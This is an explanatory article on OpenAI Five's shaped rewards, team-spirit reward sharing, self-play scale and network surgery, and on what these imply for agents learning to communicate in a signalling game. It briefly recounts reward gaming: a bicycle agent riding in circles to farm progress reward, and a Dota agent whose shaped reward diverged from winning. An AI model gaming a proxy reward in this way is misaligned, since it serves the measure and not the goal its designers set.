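# Reward Design and Training Scale in Team-Game AI, and What They Offer for Learning to Communicate

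## Background: rewards, separate learners and message codes

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes itself so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such programs, or agents, into one world. Its best-known demonstrations come from team video games. For example, OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained to play the five-against-five game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions in 2019.

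A smaller line of research gives agents a channel for messages that have no agreed meaning, and studies whether a shared code develops. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 such publications. Both lines train agents with much the same algorithms, which raises the question of whether the methods that taught agents to fight as a team could also teach them to talk. There is a specific reason to doubt it, which a game with two states and two messages can show once some terms are defined.

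### Policies, rewards and credit

An agent's policy maps what the agent has observed to probabilities over its actions. In the large game systems, the policy is a neural network, and learning means changing the network's weights. The aim is to maximise the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. A reward t steps ahead is then multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its face value.

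Policy-gradient methods estimate which small change to the weights would raise expected reward, and then make that change. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, starts from one of the oldest and simplest of them, REINFORCE. The agent plays an episode to the end and then, for each action a that it took after a history h of observations and actions, applies an update which in its common form reads

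θ ← θ + α (G − b) ∇ log π(a | h)

Here θ stands for the weights, α for the step size, π(a | h) for the probability the policy gave the action, and G for the discounted reward that followed. The baseline b is typically an estimate of the reward the agent could expect at that point, made by a second learned function called a critic. The update makes an action more probable if it turned out better than expected and less probable if it turned out worse. Schulman and colleagues refined this idea in 2017 with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which reuses each batch of experience for several small updates and removes the incentive to push an action's probability far from its value when the agent collected the batch.

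The weakness of this update is that G includes all later rewards, whoever caused them. If the only reward is for winning at the end of a long match, every move by every teammate on the winning side gets credit for the win, including the blunders. Working out which action, by which agent, caused a later reward is called the credit assignment problem. The errors average out over enough matches, but this can take a very large number of them.

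Team games add partial observation, meaning that each agent sees only some of the world. Its policy therefore needs a memory of earlier observations. Amato points out that a policy reacting only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the history.

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as training an agent against copies or past versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. A curriculum is an ordering of training tasks or conditions, usually from easier to harder. Self-play creates one kind of curriculum automatically, and designers often add others by hand.

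### Extra rewards that leave the goal alone

Reward shaping means adding intermediate rewards when the real reward comes late. The agent can learn to collect these instead of pursuing the real reward. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, retells the standard example from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for progress on the way. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the progress reward repeatedly without reaching the goal.

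Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of extra reward that rules this out. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for every state s of the world that expresses how promising the state looks. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of the real reward,

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The proof is a cancellation. Over an episode of T steps the discounted extras add up to

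[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If designers set the potential of all final states to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That number depends on where the agent started and on nothing it did afterwards. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Take the bicycle, with no discounting and a potential equal to minus the distance from the goal in metres. Riding from 10 metres to 9 earns 1, riding back costs 1, and a circle earns nothing.

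Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that an extra reward of any other form may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows something more about the task. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive factor does not change which policies are optimal. The potential may change during training, provided each step uses the old state's potential from when the agent left it and the new state's potential from when the agent reached it. Bahrpeyma credits this extension to Devlin and Kudenko.

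The theorem concerns a single agent's best policy; with several agents, the corresponding guarantee covers equilibria instead. The theorem also does not guarantee faster learning. For simple learners that keep a table of values, shaping by Φ is equivalent to starting with Φ already in the table, so it speeds up learning if Φ is a good guess of those values and slows it down if Φ is a poor one. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly reports that how much an agent gains from a potential depends on its initial value estimates and the task's own rewards, and that adding a constant to the potential can change the benefit.

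### Acting apart and learning apart

A team of agents can share a great deal or almost nothing, and Amato sorts the possibilities into three arrangements.

Under central control, one network receives every agent's observations and chooses every agent's action, so the team acts as a single agent. This is the most powerful arrangement and the hardest to scale, because the possible combinations of observations and actions multiply with each added agent. Amato works out a small case with four agents, four actions each, five possible observations and ten steps. With separate players, the number of possible policies, or ways to play, has more than 23 million digits. Under central control, it has about 2 × 10²⁸ digits. Most of the extra policies make one agent's action depend on something that only another agent saw, so designers cannot simply split them into a separate policy for each agent.

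The most common arrangement is central training with decentralised execution. Training can use any information, but afterwards each agent chooses its actions from its own inputs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual pattern. Each agent i has a policy π_i(a_i | o_i) that depends only on its own observation o_i, while a shared critic, discarded after training, may take the full state and every agent's actions as input.

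Separate learners have no such phase. Each agent updates its own weights from its own observations and actions and the reward, and the agents share no weights, gradients or critic. Each agent's teammates are part of its environment, and because they are learning too, that environment keeps changing.

In parameter sharing, several agents use one set of weights. The agents may act on entirely separate observations, but an update to one updates them all, so Amato counts parameter sharing as central training. That includes the standard implementations of "Independent PPO", a well-known method with impressive results, because they share parameters.

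In theory, learning separately is less of a handicap than it sounds. Amato reports a 2000 result by Peshkin and colleagues that if all the agents update at the same time and on the same episodes, the team's gradient splits exactly into gradients that each agent can follow alone. Later work compared shared critics with separate ones and found that the shared ones often do no better in practice. So if separate learners fail to develop a code, the lack of a central trainer cannot be the whole explanation, and part of the problem must lie in the reward they are all trying to maximize.

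### A game with two states and two messages

Formally, a message is an action that changes only what another agent observes. Amato notes that the ordinary sets of actions and observations can include messages without any new theory. If messages are free, instant and noiseless, the ideal behaviour is for every agent to send everything it sees. But a symbol has no meaning at first, and the sender and receiver have to learn the same meaning for it.

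In the philosopher David Lewis's signalling game, which Peters and colleagues credit with shaping the whole field, a speaker describes an object and a listener has to pick it out from several. The smallest example reduces this game to two equally likely states, A and B. The speaker sees the state and sends message 1 or message 0. The listener sees only the message and guesses the state. Both receive a reward of 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

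Let pA be the probability that the speaker sends message 1 in state A, and pB the probability that it does so in state B. Let q1 be the probability that the listener guesses A after message 1, and q0 the probability that it guesses A after message 0. In state A the guess is right with probability

pA·q1 + (1 − pA)·q0 = q0 + pA(q1 − q0)

In state B the listener wrongly guesses A with probability q0 + pB(q1 − q0), and is right the rest of the time. Averaging over the two states, the lone q0 cancels and the expected reward is

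R = ½ + ½(pA − pB)(q1 − q0)

The first difference measures how much the speaker's messages reveal, the second how much the listener's guesses depend on them. The gradients are

∂R/∂pA = ½(q1 − q0) and ∂R/∂pB = −½(q1 − q0)

∂R/∂q1 = ½(pA − pB) and ∂R/∂q0 = −½(pA − pB)

The speaker's gradient depends only on the listener's difference, and vice versa, so neither improves much unless the other has already begun to. Suppose both differences are 0.02, about what random starting weights might give. The reward is then 0.5002, against 0.5 for pure guessing, and the speaker's gradient with respect to pA is 0.01. If the listener decoded perfectly, with q1 − q0 = 1, the same gradient would be 0.5, fifty times as large.

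That last case also describes an ordinary move. If the speaker can press button A or button B itself, the reward becomes ½ + ½(pA − pB), with a gradient of ½ from the first game to the last. The rules of the game fix what each button does from the start, whereas the effect of a message depends on another learner that doesn't yet know what it means. Some moves also depend on another learner, and an ambush that works only if two players both join it has the same multiplied form. But many moves in a team game are useful even when a player acts alone, and a designer can reward those directly.

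Agents estimate the gradient from samples, so a small gradient is hard to distinguish from noise. In this game, with probabilities near one half and a baseline of ½, the update formula above gives a gradient estimate for pA of +1 or −1 whenever the state is A, and 0 whenever it is B. The true value is 0.01, while the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.7. The speaker would have to average about 5,000 games to reduce the noise to the size of the true gradient, compared with one game if the listener were perfect.

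At the centre of the flat region, both differences and all four gradients are zero, and the speaker sends noise that the listener ignores. Game theorists call this babbling. The standard model is from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), in which an informed sender signals to a receiver whose action affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender reports only which of several intervals its information falls into. Babbling is the extreme case with a single interval, where the message reveals nothing. Crawford and Sobel showed that, in a certain sense, communication becomes more informative as the two parties' interests become more similar. In the two-state game the interests are identical, but babbling is still an equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing alone.

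With equal odds, babbling looks easy for learners to leave, because raising both differences to 0.2 together increases the reward to 0.52. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons why babbling can persist anyway. First, researchers often give agents a small bonus for random behaviour to keep them exploring, and this pushes the speaker back towards random messages. Second, if the listener has a single best action without any message, it does better to ignore messages that are only slightly informative.

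The two-state game shows how strong the second effect is. If state A is 70% likely and the speaker sends message 1 with probability 0.51 in A and 0.49 in B, then A still has a probability of about 69% after message 0, the one that hints at B. The listener's best reply is therefore to guess A every time, which earns 0.7. The speaker's gradient is then exactly zero. A speaker equally reliable in both states would have to send the right message more than 70% of the time before the listener could gain by using it. More games would not help this pair, because they would only give a more precise estimate of a gradient that is zero.

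Eccles and colleagues often saw agents fail to use the channel at all. Agents that did begin to use it meaningfully went on to find at least a locally good code, so most of the difficulty is in getting started. However, the formula gives a perfect score to two opposite codes, one in which message 1 means A and one in which it means B, and a speaker trained on one code scores zero with a listener trained on the other.

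OpenAI Five learned teamwork through shaped rewards, a gradually rising share of team reward, staged changes to its training and an enormous amount of self-play. Fully shared reward is not enough for learning a code, because the speaker and listener in the two-state game have it from the beginning and can still fail to learn one. More experience would be enough for the pair with equal odds, but it would not help the 70% pair. Which parts of the team-game training method get agents off this flat region?

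## OpenAI Five: the reward and how teammates shared it

Dota 2 is a video game between two teams of five. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. The teams' bases are in opposite corners of a square map, connected by three lanes with defensive towers along them. A team wins by destroying the ancient, the main building in the enemy base. Small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march down the lanes and attack any enemy units or buildings they reach. Heroes that kill creeps or enemy heroes gain gold, which buys items, and experience, which improves their abilities. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. OpenAI Five played with 17 of the game's 117 heroes. It chose about 20,000 actions per hero in a typical game, which lasts about 45 minutes.

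The five heroes on a team therefore make about 100,000 choices before the game ends, which makes credit assignment from the result alone very noisy. OpenAI's main remedy was a set of intermediate rewards, which *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) lists in full. The designers wrote the list at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game, and later made only minor changes.

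### What earned points

The main entries, before any adjustment, were:

| Event | Points | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Team |
| Change in the ancient's health (as a fraction of its maximum) | 5 | Team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5, by type | Team |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives its holder once | 5 | Team |
| Unlocking "mega" creeps, a much stronger kind | 4 | Team |
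| Losing the courier, a unit that carries items | −2 | Team |
| Gold gained, per unit | 0.006 | Solo |
| Experience gained, per unit | 0.002 | Solo |
| Change in own health (as a fraction of the maximum) | 2 | Solo |
| Change in own mana, which powers abilities (same measure) | 0.75 | Solo |
| Dying | −1 | Solo |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Solo |
| Last hit (the killing blow on a creep) | −0.16 | Solo |
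| Being in the wrong lane, per second | −0.15 | Solo |

Each of the five heroes receives the full amount of a team reward, while only the hero responsible receives a solo reward. The team therefore gets 30 points in total for destroying a barracks and 1.8 for gaining 300 gold. Heroes receive two-thirds of the reward for a building steadily as it loses health and the last third when it falls, so they still get some reward if an attack fails halfway.

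Killing an enemy hero subtracts points because the gold and experience from the kill already earn so many that the designers wanted to lower the total. The penalty for a last hit has the same purpose. A hero with a fraction x of its health left holds x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴ points, so it loses about 0.56 points with the first half of its health and about 1.44 with the second. The designers chose this curve once and never tuned it.

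The lane penalty was meant to encourage exploration. At one stage of the project, the agents preferred to move as a group of five down a single lane, which earned high rewards in the short term but gave up the resources of the other lanes. The designers then assigned each hero at random to some of the lanes during training and penalized it for leaving them. The penalty was 0.15 points per second, so a hero lost slightly more from seven seconds in the wrong lane than from dying. Berner and colleagues later ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one component to measure its effect, and found that the lane assignments had made little difference.

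Berner and colleagues modelled the whole reward list loosely on potential-based shaping, but they note that the guarantee Ng and colleagues proved does not apply to it. The health reward comes close to the right form, since a hero that loses health and soon recovers it ends up about where it started. The gold reward does not, because a hero keeps its points for gold until the end of the game, even after spending or losing the gold, and the proof requires the potential to be the same in every final state. Two wins in which a hero earned different amounts of gold therefore give different total rewards, and the policy with the highest expected total need not be the one that wins most often.

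OpenAI (2018) reported that the heroes in an early version gave up some gold to gather for attacks on towers, as professional players do. The exact reward weights seem not to have been critical. The version that first beat amateur teams had a bug that gave a large negative reward for reaching level 25, and the developers found it only afterwards.

### The enemy's average and the clock

OpenAI made two adjustments to these rewards. The first was to subtract the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward. Without this, both teams could do well by leaving each other alone and collecting gold, and OpenAI said it wanted to prevent such arrangements. With the subtraction, if all ten heroes gain 300 gold, each gets 1.8 − 1.8 = 0. If one hero gains 300 gold and nobody else earns anything, that hero gets 1.8 and each of its five enemies loses 0.36. The ten rewards always add up to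 zero. A win is then worth 5 points to each winner and −5 to each loser.

The second adjustment dealt with the fact that heroes become far stronger during a game. A hero that struggles to kill one creep in the opening may later kill many with a single blow, so the last part of the game produces many more points than the first. Left uncorrected, this would make the agents learn mostly about late play. The training code therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

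0.6^(T / 10 min)

where T is the time since the game began. The factor is 0.6 after 10 minutes, 0.36 after 20 and about 0.13 after 40. The same 300 gold that earns 1.8 points at the start earns only 0.23 at minute 40.

This also changes how much the intermediate rewards count relative to winning. A win earns 5 points, which equals the reward for about 830 gold at the start of a game and about 6,400 gold at minute 40. The shaped reward is therefore closest to the true objective late in the game, when one side is likely to be near winning.

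### Dividing a reward among five heroes

Solo rewards tell the learning algorithm which hero's actions to reinforce, but they give a hero no reason to care what its teammates earn. The heroes had no message channel, and OpenAI described a single number, team spirit, as the control on their teamwork. If hero i earns ρᵢ and the team's average is ρ̄, then at team spirit τ the hero receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

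If one hero gains 300 gold at the start of a game and its teammates gain nothing, the hero earns a reward of 1.8 before other adjustments, and the team average is 0.36. With team spirit at τ = 0.3, that hero receives 0.7 × 1.8 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 1.368, and each teammate receives 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.108. At τ = 1, all five receive 0.36. The total is 1.8 in every case, so team spirit only redistributes reward within the team.

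Team spirit doesn't change the team entries, because all five heroes already receive the same amount for those. Even at τ = 0, every hero gets the full 5 points for a win and the full reward for each tower. Berner and colleagues describe that setting as "every hero for themselves", but that description applies only to things like gold, health and deaths.

Team spirit can still change what a hero should do. Suppose a hero can save two teammates by dying in their place, and count only the direct penalty of one point per death. At team spirit τ, the hero loses 1 − 0.8τ points for its own death and 0.2τ for each teammate's. Saving both teammates avoids a loss of 0.4τ, so the sacrifice raises the hero's reward only if τ is above about 0.83. At 0.3, the hero would lose 0.76 points by dying and avoid losing only 0.12. At 0.8, the sacrifice still lowers its reward slightly. At 1, a teammate's death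 counts the same as its own.

Sharing rewards still had a purpose even though all five heroes ran copies of the same network. Training credited each hero's actions according to that hero's own reward, so without sharing, the network could learn to play every hero selfishly.

### Why start with a low value?

Berner and colleagues say they ultimately care about τ = 1, which seems to suit the aim of winning as a team, but they started lower because high team spirit makes the gradient noisier. At high team spirit, a hero that plays badly still receives reward when a teammate plays well. Lower team spirit gives heroes clearer feedback while they learn to move, fight and use their abilities.

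A simplified case shows how the noise grows. Assume that the five heroes' solo rewards vary independently and by equal amounts, and that a given action affects only the reward of the hero taking it. Raising τ then does two things to that hero's reward: it shrinks the part that the action influences, to 1 − 0.8τ of its size, and it adds random variation from four teammates, each with weight 0.2τ. The number of samples needed to detect the action's effect is then

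1 + 4(0.2τ)² / (1 − 0.8τ)²

times the number needed at τ = 0. For the 300 gold above, this gives:

| Team spirit | Earner receives | Each teammate receives | Samples needed, relative to τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.368 | 0.108 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 0.18 | 1.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.648 | 0.288 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 5 |

On these assumptions, moderate sharing has almost no downside, and most of the downside comes as τ rises from 0.8 to 1. In real matches, though, heroes who fight together earn rewards together, and the critic can remove some of the noise by predicting part of what teammates will earn. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of sharing. When an action mainly helps a teammate, such as protecting it, low team spirit hides most of the signal. At τ = 0, the only signal left comes through the team entries and whatever the hero itself gains later.

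The schedules differed between versions. In June 2018, OpenAI described raising team spirit from 0 to 1 over training. For the agent that later beat the world champions, it rose from 0.3 to 1. It must have reached 1 by late November 2018, because Berner and colleagues report that it was already 1 when they added an item to the game that month. The agent therefore trained with full sharing for more than four months before the championship match in April 2019.

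OpenAI later trained a second agent from scratch in the final version of the game. Its team spirit started at 0.3 and began rising to 0.8 after about 13 days. The change took only a day or two in a run of about two months, so the "gradual" rise was fairly abrupt. OpenAI planned to raise it to 1.0 later, but the agent matched the original's skill before then, and OpenAI stopped the run once the agent was winning over 98% of games against the original.

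That result is evidence against the claim that superhuman Dota requires full reward sharing. It does not show that 0.8 is better than 1.0, because the second agent also had the advantage of training in the final version of the game throughout.

### How well did OpenAI test team spirit?

Berner and colleagues measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating computed from match results. On their scale, random play has a rating of 0, and the version that beat the world champions has a rating of 254. If two agents are about 8.3 points apart, the stronger one wins 80% of games. For each experiment, they counted the policy versions a standard training run needed to first reach a given rating, and divided this by the number the altered run needed. A result above 1 means the change sped up learning.

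Training at full scale was too expensive to repeat for every setting, so the ablations used batches an eighth the size of the second agent's and covered about the first week of training. Most settings were run only once. Four runs of the unaltered setup differed by about 2 TrueSkill points, and the researchers used this figure to estimate the uncertainty in the other results.

In the experiment, a team spirit of 0 was best at ratings below 125. Values of 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and 0.5 gave the largest speed-up at ratings of 150 and 175. This is what we would expect if heroes need to learn individual skills before they learn to use them together. With so few runs, the general shift towards more sharing is more believable than the exact ranking of 0.3 and 0.5.

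The published schedule doesn't follow these results closely. The second agent stayed at 0.3 until its rating reached about 210, well past the point where 0.5 had done better in the small experiments. Berner and colleagues say the schedule was far from optimised, so an earlier increase might well have helped.

Berner and colleagues did not run the corresponding comparison late in training. The highest rating in the comparison they did run was 175, which is 79 points below the agent that beat the champions. They expect τ = 1 to be best late in training because it optimises the reward they care about, but they present this as a hypothesis. Their argument is slightly weaker than it sounds, because even at τ = 1 the heroes maximise the team's shaped points, which are only a stand-in for winning.

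An unplanned result gives some indirect evidence about the late stage. Divine Rapier is a powerful item that falls to the ground when its holder dies, and either an ally or an enemy can then pick it up. The original agent learned to play with it without trouble. The second agent's reward and rating both fell when it began using the item, and it improved again only after the researchers removed it. They guessed that the item made rewards too variable for the critic to learn reliable values, and that the original agent avoided this problem because it was already at τ = 1 when the researchers added the item. With full sharing, a Rapier that passes from one ally to another moves no reward between them, which fits the guess. But the two runs differed in other ways, and the researchers did not test this explanation.

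The researchers also tried training without a team spirit schedule. Early on, the training code picked one of four team spirit values at random for each game and gave the agent a set of 128 learned numbers that identified the value. The researchers hoped the agent would explore styles ranging from very selfish to very selfless. After a short period, they decided this wasn't helping and turned it off. They didn't publish a controlled comparison, so the attempt is weak evidence about whether a longer trial would have worked.

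Berner and colleagues' tools could not easily remove parts of a trained network, so one set of the 128 numbers stayed in the model as a permanent input. Much later, a team member found by chance that with all of these numbers set to zero, the agent won about 55% of games against its unaltered self. The team believes training had missed this improvement because the shaped reward stayed about the same while the win rate went up. If so, this is a direct example of the gap left by the missing guarantee, because the agent could get better at winning without getting better at the task it was training on.

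### Sharing in other games

Results from other games suggest that the best amount of sharing depends on the task. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained agents in small grid worlds where individual and group interests conflict. Each agent kept a fixed proportion of its own reward and divided the rest equally among the others, which is equivalent to the team spirit formula. In Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody spends time cleaning a river. Agents did best there when another agent's reward counted half as much as their own, which corresponds to τ ≈ 0.83 in a team of five, and did worse with full sharing. In Gift Refinement, where tokens become more valuable when an agent gives them away, cooperation needed full sharing.

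OpenAI's rising schedule has not worked especially well elsewhere either. In *Megaverse*, Petrenko, Wijmans and colleagues (2021) raised team spirit from 0 to 1 over the first billion steps in a set of three-dimensional tasks. This helped only in TowerBuilding, and had no effect or did harm in the other tasks. In TowerBuilding, agents stack boxes, and the reward for placing a box doubles with each level of height. Tall towers need ramps of lower boxes, so one agent can do essential work while another collects most of the points for it, which may be why sharing helped.

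A cooking game shows how an agent can need a share of someone else's reward. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) compared two ways of distributing the same intermediate rewards in a kitchen where only one chef can supply ingredients. When the chefs shared the rewards, they learned to cooperate. When only the chef who performed the rewarded action received them, the final return fell to 0.4, with a drop in every run. For one of the two reward functions tested, useful ingredient placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. The supplier had mostly stopped supplying ingredients because its work mainly led to rewards for others. An agent that can help only by sending messages is in much the same position.

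Even with team spirit (τ) at 0, OpenAI Five's heroes always shared the rewards for buildings and for winning. This may partly explain why low team spirit did so little damage in early training. The Dota experiments therefore never tested purely individual rewards.

### Learning from wins and losses alone

OpenAI first used a simpler version of Dota, with one hero on each side, to test how much the agents needed the list of points. An agent rewarded only for winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly than usual and stalled for a while in the middle of training. It reached a rating of 70, about the level of a semi-professional, while the best agent with shaped rewards reached 90. These ratings come from one-against-one games, so they can't be compared with the ones above.

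A result from the same period suggested that some of the hand-written rewards were unnecessary. In the one-against-one game, OpenAI had used a special reward to teach "creep blocking", standing in the way of one's own creeps to slow them down. A team member later left a two-against-two agent training over a holiday, and it learned the technique without any such reward.

With a single hero, though, there are no teammates to complicate credit assignment. In April 2019 nadipity, an OpenAI developer answering questions on Reddit, wrote that the team had not yet tried a pure win-or-lose reward with five heroes. The team later tried it at the same small scale as the other ablations. The agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, far above the 100 to 105 or so of a hand-written program that can beat beginners, and it beat that program consistently. Berner and colleagues call the result surprising.

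The agent without shaped rewards needed many more samples than the one with them. The experiment also lengthened the time horizon over which the agent counts future rewards, from 180 seconds to an hour. Some increase was necessary because a win 20 minutes away counts for roughly 0.1% of its full value with a 180-second horizon, compared with about 72% with an hour. Shaped rewards make a short horizon workable because the agent is rewarded for gold and towers during the game. The slower learning therefore reflects both the loss of these intermediate rewards and the greater difficulty of estimating rewards far into the future.

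A win-or-lose reward is also fully shared. Every hero on a team receives the same number, so team spirit has no effect and no hero gets individual credit. The Dota heroes trained this way still learned some teamwork, although they had the help of a shared network. The agent played the openings of games less well than the one with shaped rewards, but it learned to coordinate fights towards the end, when the result is only a short time away. More recently, *Avalon-M1* (2026) deliberately made the same choice with language models, training all its agents on one collective reward with no individual credit.

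## OpenAI Five: training scale, gradual changes and shared information

Learning only from wins and losses takes an enormous number of games, but OpenAI Five needed a great many even with shaped rewards. According to OpenAI, it had played about 45,000 years of Dota against itself in ten months by the time it beat the world champions.

All of that experience trained one neural network with about 159 million weights, most of them in an LSTM, a type of network with a memory that it updates at every step. Every 0.13 seconds of game time, the network takes in about 16,000 numbers describing the visible part of the game and chooses a hero's next action. The learning algorithm, PPO, was already standard in 2018, but the amount of data and the computing system that supplied it were unusual.

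### The training loop

Berner and colleagues divided the work among several groups of machines. Ordinary processors ran the games, and a pool of graphics processors (GPUs) ran the network to choose the heroes' actions. A second pool of GPUs, the optimizers, computed updates to the network's weights, and a central store kept the latest version.

The game machines did not wait for a match to end. They sent off their experience after every 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play. After every 32 updates, the optimizers published a new version of the weights, and the game machines switched to it in the middle of a match. At the peak, 1,536 optimizer GPUs each processed 120 samples of 16 steps, so a single update averaged over

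1,536 × 120 × 16 = 2,949,120 steps

with five heroes' decisions in each. Over the whole run, batches ranged from about 1 to 3 million steps.

The latest policy played against itself in 80% of games and against older versions in the other 20%, because an agent that only ever faces its latest self can forget how to beat anything else. Each stored version i has a score qᵢ, and the training code picks it with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^qᵢ. If the current agent beats it, its score falls by

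0.01 / (N pᵢ)

where N is the number of stored versions. If the old version wins, its score stays the same. Dividing by pᵢ means that a version that plays half as often loses twice as much per defeat. Versions that always lose therefore fade at the same average rate, while those that can still win keep coming back.

By the championship match, the optimizers had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of computation, or about 6.7 × 10²² operations. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. This figure excludes side experiments, false starts, and the machines that ran the games and chose the actions. The optimizers made up only about 30% of the cost.

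### Bigger batches and fresher data

Averaging over more steps makes the gradient less noisy. In the two-state game with equal odds, averaging over a million games would cut the noise to about 7% of the speaker's true gradient, so one update would almost certainly move the speaker in the right direction. This averaging would still not help the pair with 70% odds.

In Dota, Berner and colleagues compared batches of about 123,000 and 983,000 steps. With the larger batch, the agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 175 about 2.5 times faster, but each update used eight times as much data and computing power, so reaching that rating took about 3.2 times as much computation. OpenAI used the extra computation to save time. The researchers estimate that training the second agent at the smaller batch size would have taken at least five months instead of two.

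The gain from larger batches grew as the agents improved, so these early results may understate it. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) gives some support for this. It estimates that the "gradient noise scale", roughly the batch size at which adding more data starts to bring diminishing returns, was 10 million or more for an early version of five-against-five Dota. If that estimate is right, Berner and colleagues should have seen an almost proportional speed-up at the batch sizes they tested, but they did not find one. They used the same learning rate for every batch size, which may have limited the gain from larger batches. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) also found that the noise scale had little correlation with the best batch size for methods that learn the values of actions instead of adjusting a policy directly.

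More data did not help if it was old. In an early design, the game machines played whole matches before sending any data, so the data was sometimes hours old and thousands of updates behind. The resulting gradients were often useless or harmful, because a policy gradient estimates how to improve the policy that produced the data, and the optimizers had a different policy by then.

To measure the effect, the researchers added an artificial delay. Training slowed significantly when the data was about eight versions old, which is only a few minutes in a run of several months. In their final design, they aimed for a lag of no more than one version. Old data would be especially harmful to two learners developing a code, since it reflects how the listener used to react to a message.

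Reusing data also slowed learning, by roughly half when the optimizers used each sample two or three times. In the most extreme test, where they used each sample about six times, the agent seemed to get stuck below a rating of 75, well below the rating of the hand-written program that beats beginners. However, the researchers increased reuse by running fewer game machines, so the agent also saw less varied games.

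Waiting for perfectly fresh data was not worthwhile either, because a run that used only current data learned about as much per update as the normal setup but took nearly three times as long to reach a rating of 150. Language-model developers face the same trade-off. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) explains that a tighter limit on the age of data keeps it fresh but can leave machines idle.

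The penalty for old data may be smaller in that setting. *DORA* (2026) reports almost no loss of quality in a system that allows data up to three versions old. Answers that were one version old passed slightly less often than current ones (55.6% against 58.9%), but they were longer and came from harder problems, and the gap disappeared at equal difficulty. The contrast with Dota is loose because this comparison measured the quality of the old answers, not how quickly a model learned from them.

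### Rewards many minutes away

Berner and colleagues define the agent's time horizon as

H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the 0.133 seconds between actions and γ is the discount factor. They took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with several longer ones. The longer horizons gave higher win rates against the starting agent, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, although the gains became smaller. OpenAI Five itself went from 60 to 840 seconds over its run. The last part of that increase was probably unnecessary, since the second agent surpassed it with a horizon of 360.

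Each update uses stretches of only 16 steps, about two seconds, but the critic allows the system to learn from much later rewards. At the end of each 34-second segment, the critic's estimate stands in for all the rewards still to come, so as the estimates improve, credit for a distant reward can pass backwards through the game.

The LSTM's memory provides the other link between distant moments. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained small extra networks to predict from this memory which buildings a hero would attack and where it would go. They found signs of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In the first game against the world champions, for example, the networks predicted attacks on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was ready to take them. Successful prediction shows that the memory held information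 about what the hero would do next, which is the kind of information a teammate might want. It does not prove that the agent had a plan, since some situations make an attack likely whatever the agent intends.

### Changing the game without starting over

Valve, the company behind Dota 2, updates the game regularly, and OpenAI kept giving its agent new items, actions and observations. Training a new agent after each change would have taken too long, so the team edited the trained network and continued training it. They called this process surgery and performed it more than twenty times in ten months.

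The basic trick is to add parts that have no effect at first. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx from its inputs x, and the designers want to add an input z, such as the time until certain creeps appear. They give it a weight of zero:

y = Wx + 0·z

The network then plays exactly as before. If z is useful, gradient updates move its weight away from zero and the agent begins to use it.

This works for a timer because the timer is informative from the first game, whereas a message from an untrained partner is not. A listener with zero weight on a message ignores it, like the listener with q1 = q0 in the two-state game, and its gradient is also zero if the speaker sends noise. Surgery could therefore add a message channel without harming play, but would not get the agents to use it.

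Some changes needed other methods. When the team doubled the size of the LSTM in August 2018, they gave the new memory units small random weights, because zero weights would have left the units identical. OpenAI (2018) describes another case, in which the agent often seemed to place wards (items that let a team see part of the map) in the direction it was walking. One part of the network was choosing both where to walk and where to place a ward, so the team split it into two copies that started with the same weights but could learn separately.

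Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019), in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, automated the search for weights that could be kept after a change. In a test that added 12 new features for each hero, their method kept 98.68% of the weights. They estimate that retraining from scratch after each of 20 major surgeries would have taken 40 months instead of 10. Berner and colleagues call this a naive comparison, since they would probably have made fewer changes if each had meant starting again.

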